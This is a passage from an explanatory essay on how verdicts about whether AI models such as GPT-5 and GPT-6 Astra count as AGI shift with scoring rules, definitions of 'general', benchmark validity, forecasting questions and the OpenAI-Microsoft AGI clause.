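The harness had an even larger effect on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features.

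A change in test conditions can matter far more under one way of combining scores than another. Suppose an examiner allowed ChatGPT's saved notes in the memory tests, and GPT-5 earned 3 of the 10 points for memory storage by using them. Its AGI Score, which is a simple average, would rise from 57% to 60%, but its coherence score would rise from about 23% to 54%, as in Fourati's example. Whether to allow the notes would therefore make little difference to two examiners using the simple average, but it would be their main disagreement if they used the coherence measure.

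### Which choices moved the verdict most

The aggregation rule had the largest effect on GPT-5's score, which fell from 57% to about 23% on the coherence measure and to 0% on the geometric mean or the minimum. Nearly all of this drop came from a score of zero in one domain. Changing the weights could raise the score to 97%, but only by leaving out seven of the ten domains. The published alternatives raised it to about 73% at most. Depending on how partial credit was treated, the score ranged from 42% to 70%. For a yes-or-no verdict, the pass mark mattered most, since raising it from 40% to 50% turned a pass into a fail.

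GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it will score at least as high under any set of weights and any generalised mean. People can therefore disagree about whether GPT-5 is 0%, 57% or 97% of the way to AGI while agreeing that it is the better model. Rescoring could reverse the order of two models only if each were stronger in some domains, as may be true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

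Rescoring also can't remove differences in what the tests measure. A more lenient pass mark doesn't close the gap between GPT-5's 38.8% on OpenAI's office tasks and its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, because the two tests involve different kinds of work. Reweighting the 44 occupations in the office test wouldn't reveal GPT-5's lack of long-term memory either, because none of the test's tasks requires a model to remember something from an earlier session.

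## How much of the disagreement is about what "general" means?

Two people could agree on all of GPT-5's scores and how to combine them, but still disagree about whether it is general, because they may mean different things by "general". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight meanings of the word in machine learning alone, ranging from the variety of tasks a system can do to how much its performance surprises people.

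Most verdicts on the models of 2023 to 2025 rest on one of four meanings of "general": breadth, being able to learn, having every human ability, or being able to do people's work. All four have good arguments for them, but each leads to an odd result in at least one case.

### Breadth or learning

The best argument for breadth is that it was the original point of the term. Computer scientists took up "AGI" around 2000 because they thought their field had become too narrow. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that they were reacting to projects such as the chess program Deep Blue. A model that discusses law, writes code and translates poetry is not narrow in that way, which is roughly why Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AGI had arrived by 2023.

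Imagine a system that needs a million examples to learn each skill, and whose developers have trained it on 10,000 skills, from preparing tax returns to writing sonnets. Most users would find it very general, but it couldn't learn another skill until its developers had collected another million examples. Chollet would say that it has very little intelligence despite its many skills, because it needs so many examples to learn each one.

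Real language models are better than this imaginary one. GPT-4, for example, improved a lot at adding in base 9 after only 16 worked examples. Still, the case shows that we can't judge from breadth alone whether a system can do something its developers didn't prepare it for.

The best argument for defining generality as the ability to learn is that nobody can prepare a system for every possible use in advance, so a general system has to pick up new skills. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind make this point, and they cite Murray Shanahan, who describes AGI as AI that isn't specialised but can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human.

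Suppose a lawyer has a brain injury and can no longer form lasting memories. She can argue a point of law, follow a film and learn a new card game, but by the next morning she has forgotten the game. She would do as well as ever on ARC puzzles, which take a few minutes each. She would get zero on the AGI Score's tests of memory storage, as GPT-5 did. Reynolds doubts that a system with such a score is generally intelligent, but few people would say that the lawyer had lost her general intelligence.

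A defender of the learning view could separate the ability to work out something new within an hour from the ability to build on it the next week, since both are called "learning". The lawyer has the first ability, and GPT-5 has it to some extent, but neither has the second. This is a better reply than pointing out that the lawyer spent decades learning before her injury, because GPT-5 also learned what it knows before its parameters were fixed, though from far more text than she could ever read.

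### Every human ability or people's work

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and his co-authors defend the third meaning by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. If we don't know which human abilities are essential, it is safer to check all of them. A strong ability can also hide a missing one, as when a model uses a long prompt in place of memory. They require only abilities that well-educated people often have, not the combined knowledge of all such people.

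Even so, the list excludes people we would never call unintelligent. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that schoolchildren who pass calculus are doing what nobody could have done a few hundred years ago. A scholar from 1600 would fall well short of 100% because he lived too early to get any points for calculus or more than a few for science.

Some abilities may also limit others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik observes that young children's minds change very fast, which makes them quick learners but poor long-term planners. She thinks machines face similar limits. If she is right, it may be hard to build a system with every human ability at full strength, and a system that lacks one ability may be better at another as a result.

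The argument for the fourth meaning, work, is that it connects AGI to something people care about. A system that could do most jobs would change most people's lives, whatever it scored on puzzles or memory tests. Money can also serve as a measure, although it can mislead. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to recognise AGI only once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An AI that only chose advertisements could in principle earn that much. It would meet the reported agreement but fall far short of the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it could do only one job.

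Earnings can also understate what a system can do. Morris and colleagues note that a system might be able to do a job but earn nothing from it because the law or public opinion prevents its use. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, also have no clear price.

| Case | Broad | Learns new things | Has every human ability | Does people's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who can't form lasting memories | Yes | Yes, but forgets them | No | Some of it |
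| System with 10,000 skills, a million examples each | Yes | Very slowly | No | Perhaps much of it |
| Advertising system that earns $100 billion | No | No | No | One job |
| GPT-5 | Yes | To some extent, but forgets them | No (57% on the AGI Score) | Not reliably (38.8% on GDPval, 1.7% on freelance projects) |

The entries for GPT-5 are judgements based on its scores. It gets a clear "yes" only for breadth, so someone who takes "general" to mean breadth will disagree with nearly everyone else about GPT-5, however carefully they score it. People who hold the other three views can all agree that it wasn't yet an AGI.

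Opponents sometimes answer a claim about one meaning of "general" with evidence about another. When Chen and colleagues claimed in 2026 that current models had human-level intelligence, the reply in Marcus's newsletter drew partly on economics, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast is about work, and it could be correct even if the models were as intelligent as Chen and colleagues believe, for instance if companies were slow to use them.

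### Two rules of proof

People who agree on a meaning still need a rule for deciding when a system has met it. Chollet's rule looks for counterexamples:

1. A system as general as people can do the tasks that ordinary people find easy.
2. People can still readily devise tasks that are easy for them and that this system can't do.
3. Therefore, this system is not an AGI.

The majority rule relies on a broad set of tests:

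1. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, so any test is only a sample.
2. People fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent, so a system doesn't have to pass them all.
3. This system passes most of a broad battery, including new tasks that testers keep adding.
4. Therefore, its remaining failures probably matter little, and it counts as general for practical purposes.

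Morris and colleagues accept a version of both rules. The two are consistent as long as a system's remaining failures are, in their words, "so specialized or atypical" that they don't matter in practice. The rules conflict when a system passes nearly everything but fails at something everyone does, such as remembering what happened yesterday. The majority rule would then count the system as an AGI, and the counterexample rule would not. Morris and colleagues' reason for ignoring a few failures doesn't apply to this one, so the counterexample rule should probably take precedence.

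The counterexample rule has the advantage that nobody can train a model on tasks that don't exist yet. It also needs no complete list of tasks, since a few good examples are enough. But it can only show that a system is not an AGI. Chollet goes further in his ARC Prize article on the o3 preview, where he expects AGI to have arrived when devising counterexamples becomes impossible. This assumes that if a weakness existed, people who searched hard would have found it.

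A system very unlike us might never satisfy the rule. Which tasks we find easy depends on our senses, childhoods and evolution, and people could keep finding unexpected gaps in a machine with a different history. We would also fail to be general if the same rule were applied to us using tasks that are easy for the machine, such as reading a 300-page contract in a minute and listing the clauses that contradict each other. Someone who defines AGI as matching people can accept this, because on that definition only tasks that are easy for people count. It is a problem for anyone who wants to measure generality itself, because the rule partly measures resemblance to humans.

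It's also unclear what "easy for people" means. The average human score on ARC-AGI-2, for instance, was about 60%, and a puzzle that 40% of people get wrong is a weaker counterexample than one that everyone gets right.

The majority rule is weak because its result depends on who writes the list of tasks. Suppose a system passes 90% of office tasks and 20% of tasks that involve sight, sound or long-term memory. If office tasks make up 80% of the list, it passes 76% overall. If they make up 30%, it passes 41%. An examiner using the first list would call the system an AGI and an examiner using the second would not, even though both found the same abilities.

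Adding new tasks doesn't remove the problem. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", with an agreed process for adding tasks, because the full set is impossible to list. If a system passes 80 tasks out of 100 and its critics then add 60 that they know it will fail, it passes exactly half and loses its majority. Its developers could raise its pass rate just as easily if they chose the new tasks. The agreed process would have to prevent both, and nobody seems to have worked out how.

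### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the term AGI "a constantly moving goalpost", and others have made a similar complaint about the successive ARC tests. This complaint combines two issues that deserve different responses.

Suppose a company wants staff who speak French and tests them on a list of words. Several people pass by memorising the list but can't hold a conversation. Switching to a conversation test would leave the company's goal unchanged, whereas requiring staff to speak German as well would change it.

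In an essay for Science, Mitchell (2024) recalls that scholars once expected a machine to need general human-level intelligence to win at chess, translate between languages or hold a conversation. Machines went on to do all three without it. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. Its win showed that chess doesn't require general intelligence, which gave people a good reason to stop using chess as a test for it.

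The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, is more disputed. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people mistook the AI for the human 73% of the time, but adds that top models often make mistakes that few people would. Morris and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the test often shows how easy people are to fool. But Johnson, writing about the case made by Chen and his colleagues, presents the machine Turing imagined in 1950 as having arrived. Supporters of the test can fairly ask why it lost its authority just as machines began to pass it.

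The definition has also changed, at least once in AI's favour. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car within three to eight years. Mitchell explains that when robots turned out to be much harder to build than chess programs, people narrowed the definition of AGI to "cognitive tasks". A chatbot fails Minsky's definition because it can't grease a car, but it could still meet the narrower one.

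One way to tell whether a critic is being fair is to ask for a system that passed the old test but plainly lacked the ability in question. Chess programs are an easy example, and for ARC-AGI-1 the critic can point to the collection of specialised programs from ARC Prize's competition. A critic who rejects every test as soon as a machine passes it, and can't say what the machine lacks, holds a view that no result could change. Critics can also show that they are being fair by saying in advance what would count as success. Chollet has done this in general terms, but he hasn't said how long people would have to fail to devise new tasks before he accepted that they couldn't.

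### Doubts about the whole exercise

Some researchers think that no test of this kind could work. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book and compares such tests to the museum in it, which is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms for particular things, such as carrots, but the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

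"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark", by Raji and colleagues, compares benchmarks for "general" abilities to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. GLUE's creators built their test of language understanding from 30 proposals, gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, which they narrowed down partly on practical grounds such as licensing. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures used to test object recognition, came from the United States and 1% from China. Raji and colleagues don't think a bigger collection would solve the problem, just as more rooms wouldn't make the museum complete.

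Raji and colleagues were writing about vision and language and deliberately set AGI aside, but their objection seems even stronger against a test of all human thought. The AGI Score meets part of it. They said they would expect the tasks in a serious test of general ability to be chosen systematically or from a theory of cognition, and Hendrycks and his co-authors did take their domains from such a theory. But sampling is still a problem, because there is no list of all possible tasks to draw from at random, as there is of voters when a pollster uses a sample of a thousand to learn about millions.

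Gopnik makes a more basic objection, that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." In her view, different problems need different abilities, and no single kind of intelligence can do everything. Mitchell reports that most cognitive scientists would reject the idea that intelligence is a quantity on a single scale. They see it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that suit a particular environment and, in people, depend heavily on bodies and culture.

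This makes it hard to say what 57% of an AGI would be. A single number is still useful, because language models' scores on many tests tend to rise together. We can use it to judge which of two models is probably better overall, but not what either of them can do.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal. They think the shared word makes people believe they agree when they don't, and encourages researchers to chase high scores. They are "somewhat skeptical" that even ARC does more good than harm, given the publicity around each new record. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones and let more people help choose them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related argument, that choices about values are presented as technical ones in definitions of AGI. For example, a definition based on economically valuable work would exclude a parent looking after a child at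 home but count a nanny doing the same thing.

### Do AI tests measure what they claim to?

The sceptics' case would be weaker if ordinary AI benchmarks could at least measure narrower abilities, such as reasoning. Researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the abilities themselves, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). "Construct validity" means how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

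For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About 39% relied at least partly on data that was easy to get.

Their example of how this goes wrong is the AIME, the mathematics competition on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did well. Contestants can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on these problems therefore wouldn't predict how well it performs with larger numbers.

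Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to by comparing how they rank models. Two valid reasoning tests should rank models in a similar order and agree with each other more than with a knowledge test. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the results from 48 of them. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another.

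The researchers then tried to predict each model's individual answers, assuming either one underlying ability or two. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Treating a reasoning test and a knowledge test as measures of separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 on average, slightly less than the 0.016 gained by treating two reasoning tests as separate.

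The format of a test also mattered. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or just bad at reasoning.

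These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for overall ability. If newer models are better at everything, reasoning tests and knowledge tests will rank the models alike even if the two abilities are separate. The AGI Score did separate the two abilities in one case, where GPT-4 did well on knowledge but scored zero on reasoning. The study also left out tests that need human graders or more than one exchange, so it doesn't show whether GDPval or the tests of long-term memory are valid.

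### What a disputed measure is good for

The Apgar score, which doctors use to decide quickly whether a newborn needs help, would fail some of these checks. It rates the baby on five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and adds up the points. Desai and colleagues mention it as a score whose parts don't need to rise and fall together. Because its purpose is clear, it doesn't matter whether the total corresponds to any single property of babies.

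A measure of AGI can be useful if its purpose is clear. The AGI Score can show a developer which ability is missing, and GDPval can help an employer decide which documents to delegate. Raji and colleagues do not object to such benchmarks, provided that they test concrete, well-defined tasks and nobody presents the result as a measure of everything.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies the same idea to claims about AGI by judging each claim against a stated definition. By that standard, a 2025 model doesn't match a well-educated adult, because the definition requires parity across the full range of abilities and GPT-5 has large gaps. Someone who thinks breadth is enough can accept that judgment without changing their mind.

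Even the $100 billion profit threshold, though a poor account of intelligence, is workable in a contract because accountants can check profits. AGI is harder to define in law. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". A law against a particular danger would probably work better if it named the dangerous ability instead of AGI.

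Mitchell expects long-term scientific work, not lawsuits or media debates, to settle what AGI means. But Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI depended partly on whether GPT-4 was an AGI, and a court can't wait decades for the science. It has to use a definition that suits the dispute in front of it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't rule out that better definitions could rescue AGI as a goal. But they argue that people attach so many hopes and fears to "intelligence" and "general" that careful definitions get lost, and that these associations can be exploited to ask for more money and power. This is a good argument against the label but a weaker one against the measurements, because Hendrycks and his co-authors could publish the same ten scores as a "cognitive profile" without mentioning AGI, and researchers would learn just as much from them.

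## How far does the choice of tasks move the date of AGI?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AGI had arrived by 2023. The best model of August 2025 was only a little over halfway to AGI as measured by the AGI Score. If AGI arrives when a model passes a certain test, the date depends on which test is used, and models have passed some of the proposed tests years before others.

### Thresholds passed and thresholds still open

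The 85% in the table below is the score ARC Prize required for the Grand Prize in its competition. ARC Prize has never set a pass mark for AGI, but using 85% for all three versions of the puzzles makes their dates comparable.

| Threshold | Status | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: can attempt almost any task people can put into words | Passed in 2023 (GPT-4 and its rivals) | Sets no clear standard for how well |
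| 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | Passed in December 2024 (o3 preview, 87.5%) | Cost about $4,560 per puzzle |
| Turing test, five-minute conversations | Passed in 2025 (GPT-4.5, which people took for the human 73% of the time) | Five minutes is short |
| Parity with professionals on GDPval (50% wins or ties) | Passed between September 2025 and the ICLR conference of 2026 | Covers self-contained office tasks |
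| 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | Passed by April 2026 (GPT-5.5, 85.0%) | Models had probably seen similar puzzles |
| 85% on ARC-AGI-3 | Passed in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%) | 62.7% with the standard harness |
| Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index | Open | Best rate 15.8% |
| Level 2 on DeepMind's scale | Open, according to DeepMind's 2026 report | No official test |
| 100% on the AGI Score | Open | GPT-5 scored 57%; no official score since |
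| 100% on Fourati's coherence measure | Open | GPT-5 scored 24% |

The Turing test result comes from IEEE Spectrum, and the ARC-AGI-2 score comes from a newsletter, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The newsletter ranked GPT-5.5 second on ARC-AGI-2, so another model may have reached 85% earlier.

The date for ARC-AGI-1 also depends on the budget. The o3 preview scored 87.5% in a run that cost about $456,000 for 100 puzzles, while ARC Prize limited entries on its public leaderboard to $10,000. Within that limit, the preview scored 75.7%. The Grand Prize required an efficient, open-source program, so the preview couldn't have won it. Anyone who includes those conditions in the threshold must choose a date after December 2024.

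How close a model seems to AGI can depend heavily on which version of a test an examiner picks. GPT-5.5 had just reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2, but it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize designed both tests to measure how well a system copes with something new.

Yet this choice moved the date by less than two years. Although each version of the puzzles was harder than the last, models took about five years to reach 85% on the first, about 13 months on the second, and six months on the third.

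### A straight line to 100%

For the thresholds that are still open, it's tempting to extend past progress into the future. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and scored 27% on the AGI Score. GPT-5 came out 29 months later and scored 57%. At 30 points every 29 months, the remaining 43 points would take

43 × 29 / 30 ≈ 42 months,

and a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

Fourati's measure in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses the same ten domain scores but penalises unevenness among them. It rises from 7% for GPT-4 to 24% for GPT-5. At that pace, the remaining 76 points would take about 130 months, until mid-2036. Changing only the averaging method therefore moves the date by more than seven years.

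The other scoring rules from earlier sections give other dates.

| Scoring rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Straight line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics only | 60% | 97% | October 2025 |
| Four cognitive domains, none of them memory | 22% | 73% | Late 2026 |
| Full marks for any part with at least one point | 34% | 70% | August 2027 |
| Reynolds's example weights | 30% | 64% | Early 2028 |
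| AGI Score as published | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| No partial credit | 18% | 42% | Mid-2031 |
| Fourati's coherence measure | 7% | 24% | Mid-2036 |
| Weakest domain | 0% | 0% | Never |

These dates are not forecasts. Extending each domain of the AGI Score separately, using the points in *A Definition of AGI*, shows what is wrong with them.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Straight line reaches 10 |
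|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already there |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already there |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | August 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Early 2027 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Early 2028 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Early 2029 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Late 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Never |
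| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |

Three domains gained nothing in 29 months, and GPT-5 was still missing 23 points in them. If each domain kept improving at its own rate, the total would reach about 74% in early 2029 and level off at 77% in late 2032. The single line reaches 100% only by assuming that the total will keep rising at the old rate. But ten of the 30 points gained came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks. Another ten came from adding sight and hearing to a text-only model, which can only be done once.

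The separate lines are no better as predictions, since "never" means only that two models got the same score. Developers might give models lasting memory within a year or not for 20 years, and two scores of zero give little indication of which is more likely. Fourati's date of 2036 also depends on when models get lasting memory, because raising the memory storage score alone from zero to 30% would add nearly twice as much to the coherence score as all the progress since GPT-4.

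A straight-line forecast would have failed badly on ARC-AGI-1. The best language models' scores rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. At that rate, they would have reached 85% in 2088, but the o3 preview reached it before the end of 2024.

### Metaculus's two questions

Forecasters can allow for such jumps, but they also need to know what they are forecasting. The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about the arrival of general AI, each with its own list of tests.

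The easier question now asks about the first "weakly general" AI system. Under its earlier title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it required a single system that could do four things:

1. pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
2. score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns (if a bottle won't fit in a bag because "it" is too small, which one is too small?);
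3. match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question leaves out "weakly". Its tests, as copied by the prediction market site in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, are:

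1. a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine;
2. assembling a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using robotic hands or similar equipment;
3. at least 75% on every subject in a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and 90% on average;
4. at least 90% on a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer per problem.

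In both cases the system must be unified, so a developer can't combine a separate chess program, chatbot and robot. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

These lists would sort systems differently from the other test batteries. Neither the AGI Score nor DeepMind's scale includes physical tasks, so a model with a perfect AGI Score could still fail the harder question because it couldn't build the car. A system could also pass every test on either list without remembering anything the next day. The limit on SAT exams in the training data could even disqualify a model that is excellent at mathematics, because developers train models on so much of the internet.

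| Median forecast as of | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The October medians come from Metaculus, where about 1,800 forecasters answered the easier question and 1,900 answered the harder one. In July, the median date for the harder question was about four years later than for the easier one. In October, it was about three years later. Both medians also moved in those three months, by almost one year and two years, although the lists of tests apparently didn't change. The forecasters had changed their minds, and GPT-6 Astra's release in September may be one reason.

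Forecasts don't always move in the same direction. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2027. Over the following year, it moved 16 months later and then most of the way back.

By late October 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the date for the easier question would fall before 23 September 2026, a month earlier. This can make sense, because Metaculus would use the day developers first described the system, even if the judges accepted it much later. The forecasters may have seen a roughly one in four chance that an existing system would qualify. Some may also have left old forecasts unchanged, or predicted when AGI as they understood it would arrive, without checking whether a model could build a toy Ferrari.

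### Separating the definition from the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. Its April and May 2026 survey used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system would have to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

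In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, a condition that a news summary such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out. With a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive by then, even odds overall correspond to 62.5% on the conditional forecast (50 / 80). That falls about halfway between the experts' 2050 and 2065, which puts the unconditional date roughly in the late 2050s.

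The definition doesn't explain all of the roughly 20-year gap between 2050 and Metaculus's November 2030. The dates came from different forecasters, only one was conditional, and the survey closed almost four months before Astra came out. Comparing two dates from the same forecasters is more informative.

| Forecasters | Easier target | Median | Harder target | Median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
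| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | 2027 | General AI | 2030 | 3 years |
| The author of Astral Codex Ten | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | AI that does half of those jobs | about 2044 | 10 years |
| Superforecasters | 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | 2028 | AGI as the institute defined it | 2047 | 19 years |
| AI experts | 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | 2030 | AGI as the institute defined it | 2050 | 20 years |

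The second row comes from *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The post gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do the jobs and AI actually doing half of them, a gap it expects because companies, regulators and customers take time to adapt. The software tasks in the last two rows show how far the date moves when the tasks widen from one kind of work to nearly all desk work, though nobody claims that those software tasks amount to AGI.

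Each column of the table compares different forecasters on the same target. Superforecasters and experts were only two or three years apart, although the general public put the software tasks in 2037. In these surveys, changing the target usually moved the date more than changing the forecasters did. But even one group using one definition was very unsure of the date. The middle half of the median expert's forecast covers 26 years, from 2039 to 2065, which is more than any gap in the table.

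Wording can also move a date when the definition hardly changes. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two versions of full human-level AI. The researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. A higher standard therefore can't explain the 69-year gap, most of which probably reflects how differently people think about "tasks" and "occupations".

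Some of these forecasts already look slow. The experts and superforecasters expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. An Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd counts his own forecasts among the underestimates. These errors are a reason to move the dates earlier, but not necessarily by the same amount for each definition, because fast progress on software tasks is weak evidence about whether a model will soon outdo the best tenth of social workers.

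### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

People also disagree about dates in the past. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman told reporters that people might one day say AGI was created around this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later, Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Brockman shared the post and added that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

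Brockman's wording leaves the date of AGI uncertain by at least two model releases. OpenAI's launch materials didn't formally claim that Astra was AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Huang's September announcement that AGI had arrived was his second of the year (TechSpot, 2026). In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable forever. Fortune (2026) noted that few AI researchers accept this definition. AGI could not have existed in March and then arrived in September unless Huang had changed his definition, and he gave none in September.

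Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, Fortune (2026) reported. The question is fair, because Huang had said that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, but an incentive would not make his claim wrong. Marcus then offered ten requirements of his own and judged that Astra met one or two.

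The consultancy Forrester took a third position in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It criticised Huang for not defining AGI and Marcus for changing the criteria for it. Marcus had co-written *A Definition of AGI*, but he judged Astra by ten requirements from a bet, and Forrester thought several of them described superintelligence. The complaint has some merit, but nobody had published an AGI Score for Astra, so the definition Marcus co-wrote couldn't have settled the matter that week either.

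Whether Astra is an AGI depends on the definition, much as it did for GPT-4. Judged by breadth, Astra is an AGI, but so were the models of 2023, which makes September 2026 an odd date to choose for the arrival of AGI. Astra's most striking score was on ARC Prize's test, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Astra also seems to fall short of AGI as OpenAI's charter describes it. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can complete business workflows with many steps. A system that fails more than half of such workflows hardly fits the charter's description of "highly autonomous", though AutomationBench covers only a small sample of the work people are paid for.

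### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, the date of AGI also had contractual consequences, since Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the contract terms through public statements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies.

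OpenAI therefore had a possible reason to claim early that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft had a reason to disagree. The charter's definition was too vague to settle such a disagreement, and by 2023 the two companies had reportedly agreed on the $100 billion profit threshold.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would continue until the panel did so, according to Microsoft (2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel would still need a definition of AGI to apply, and in February 2026 the companies said that the one in their contract was unchanged.

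Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on terms that don't depend on AGI. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder also reported its removal. Under the published terms, the panel seems to have nothing left to verify. Microsoft's licence and revenue were no longer at risk when Brockman spoke of the AGI era that September.

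### What a dated claim has to state

The companies replaced a date that lawyers would have had to argue about with fixed calendar dates. Forecasters can't do the same and still say something about AGI, but they can specify what would count as AGI.

In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it. The report scores its own predictions every year, and of the previous year's ten it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. It also requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so by the end of 2027 Benaich could point to a model's breadth and claim success, while a critic could point to its memory and call the prediction a failure.

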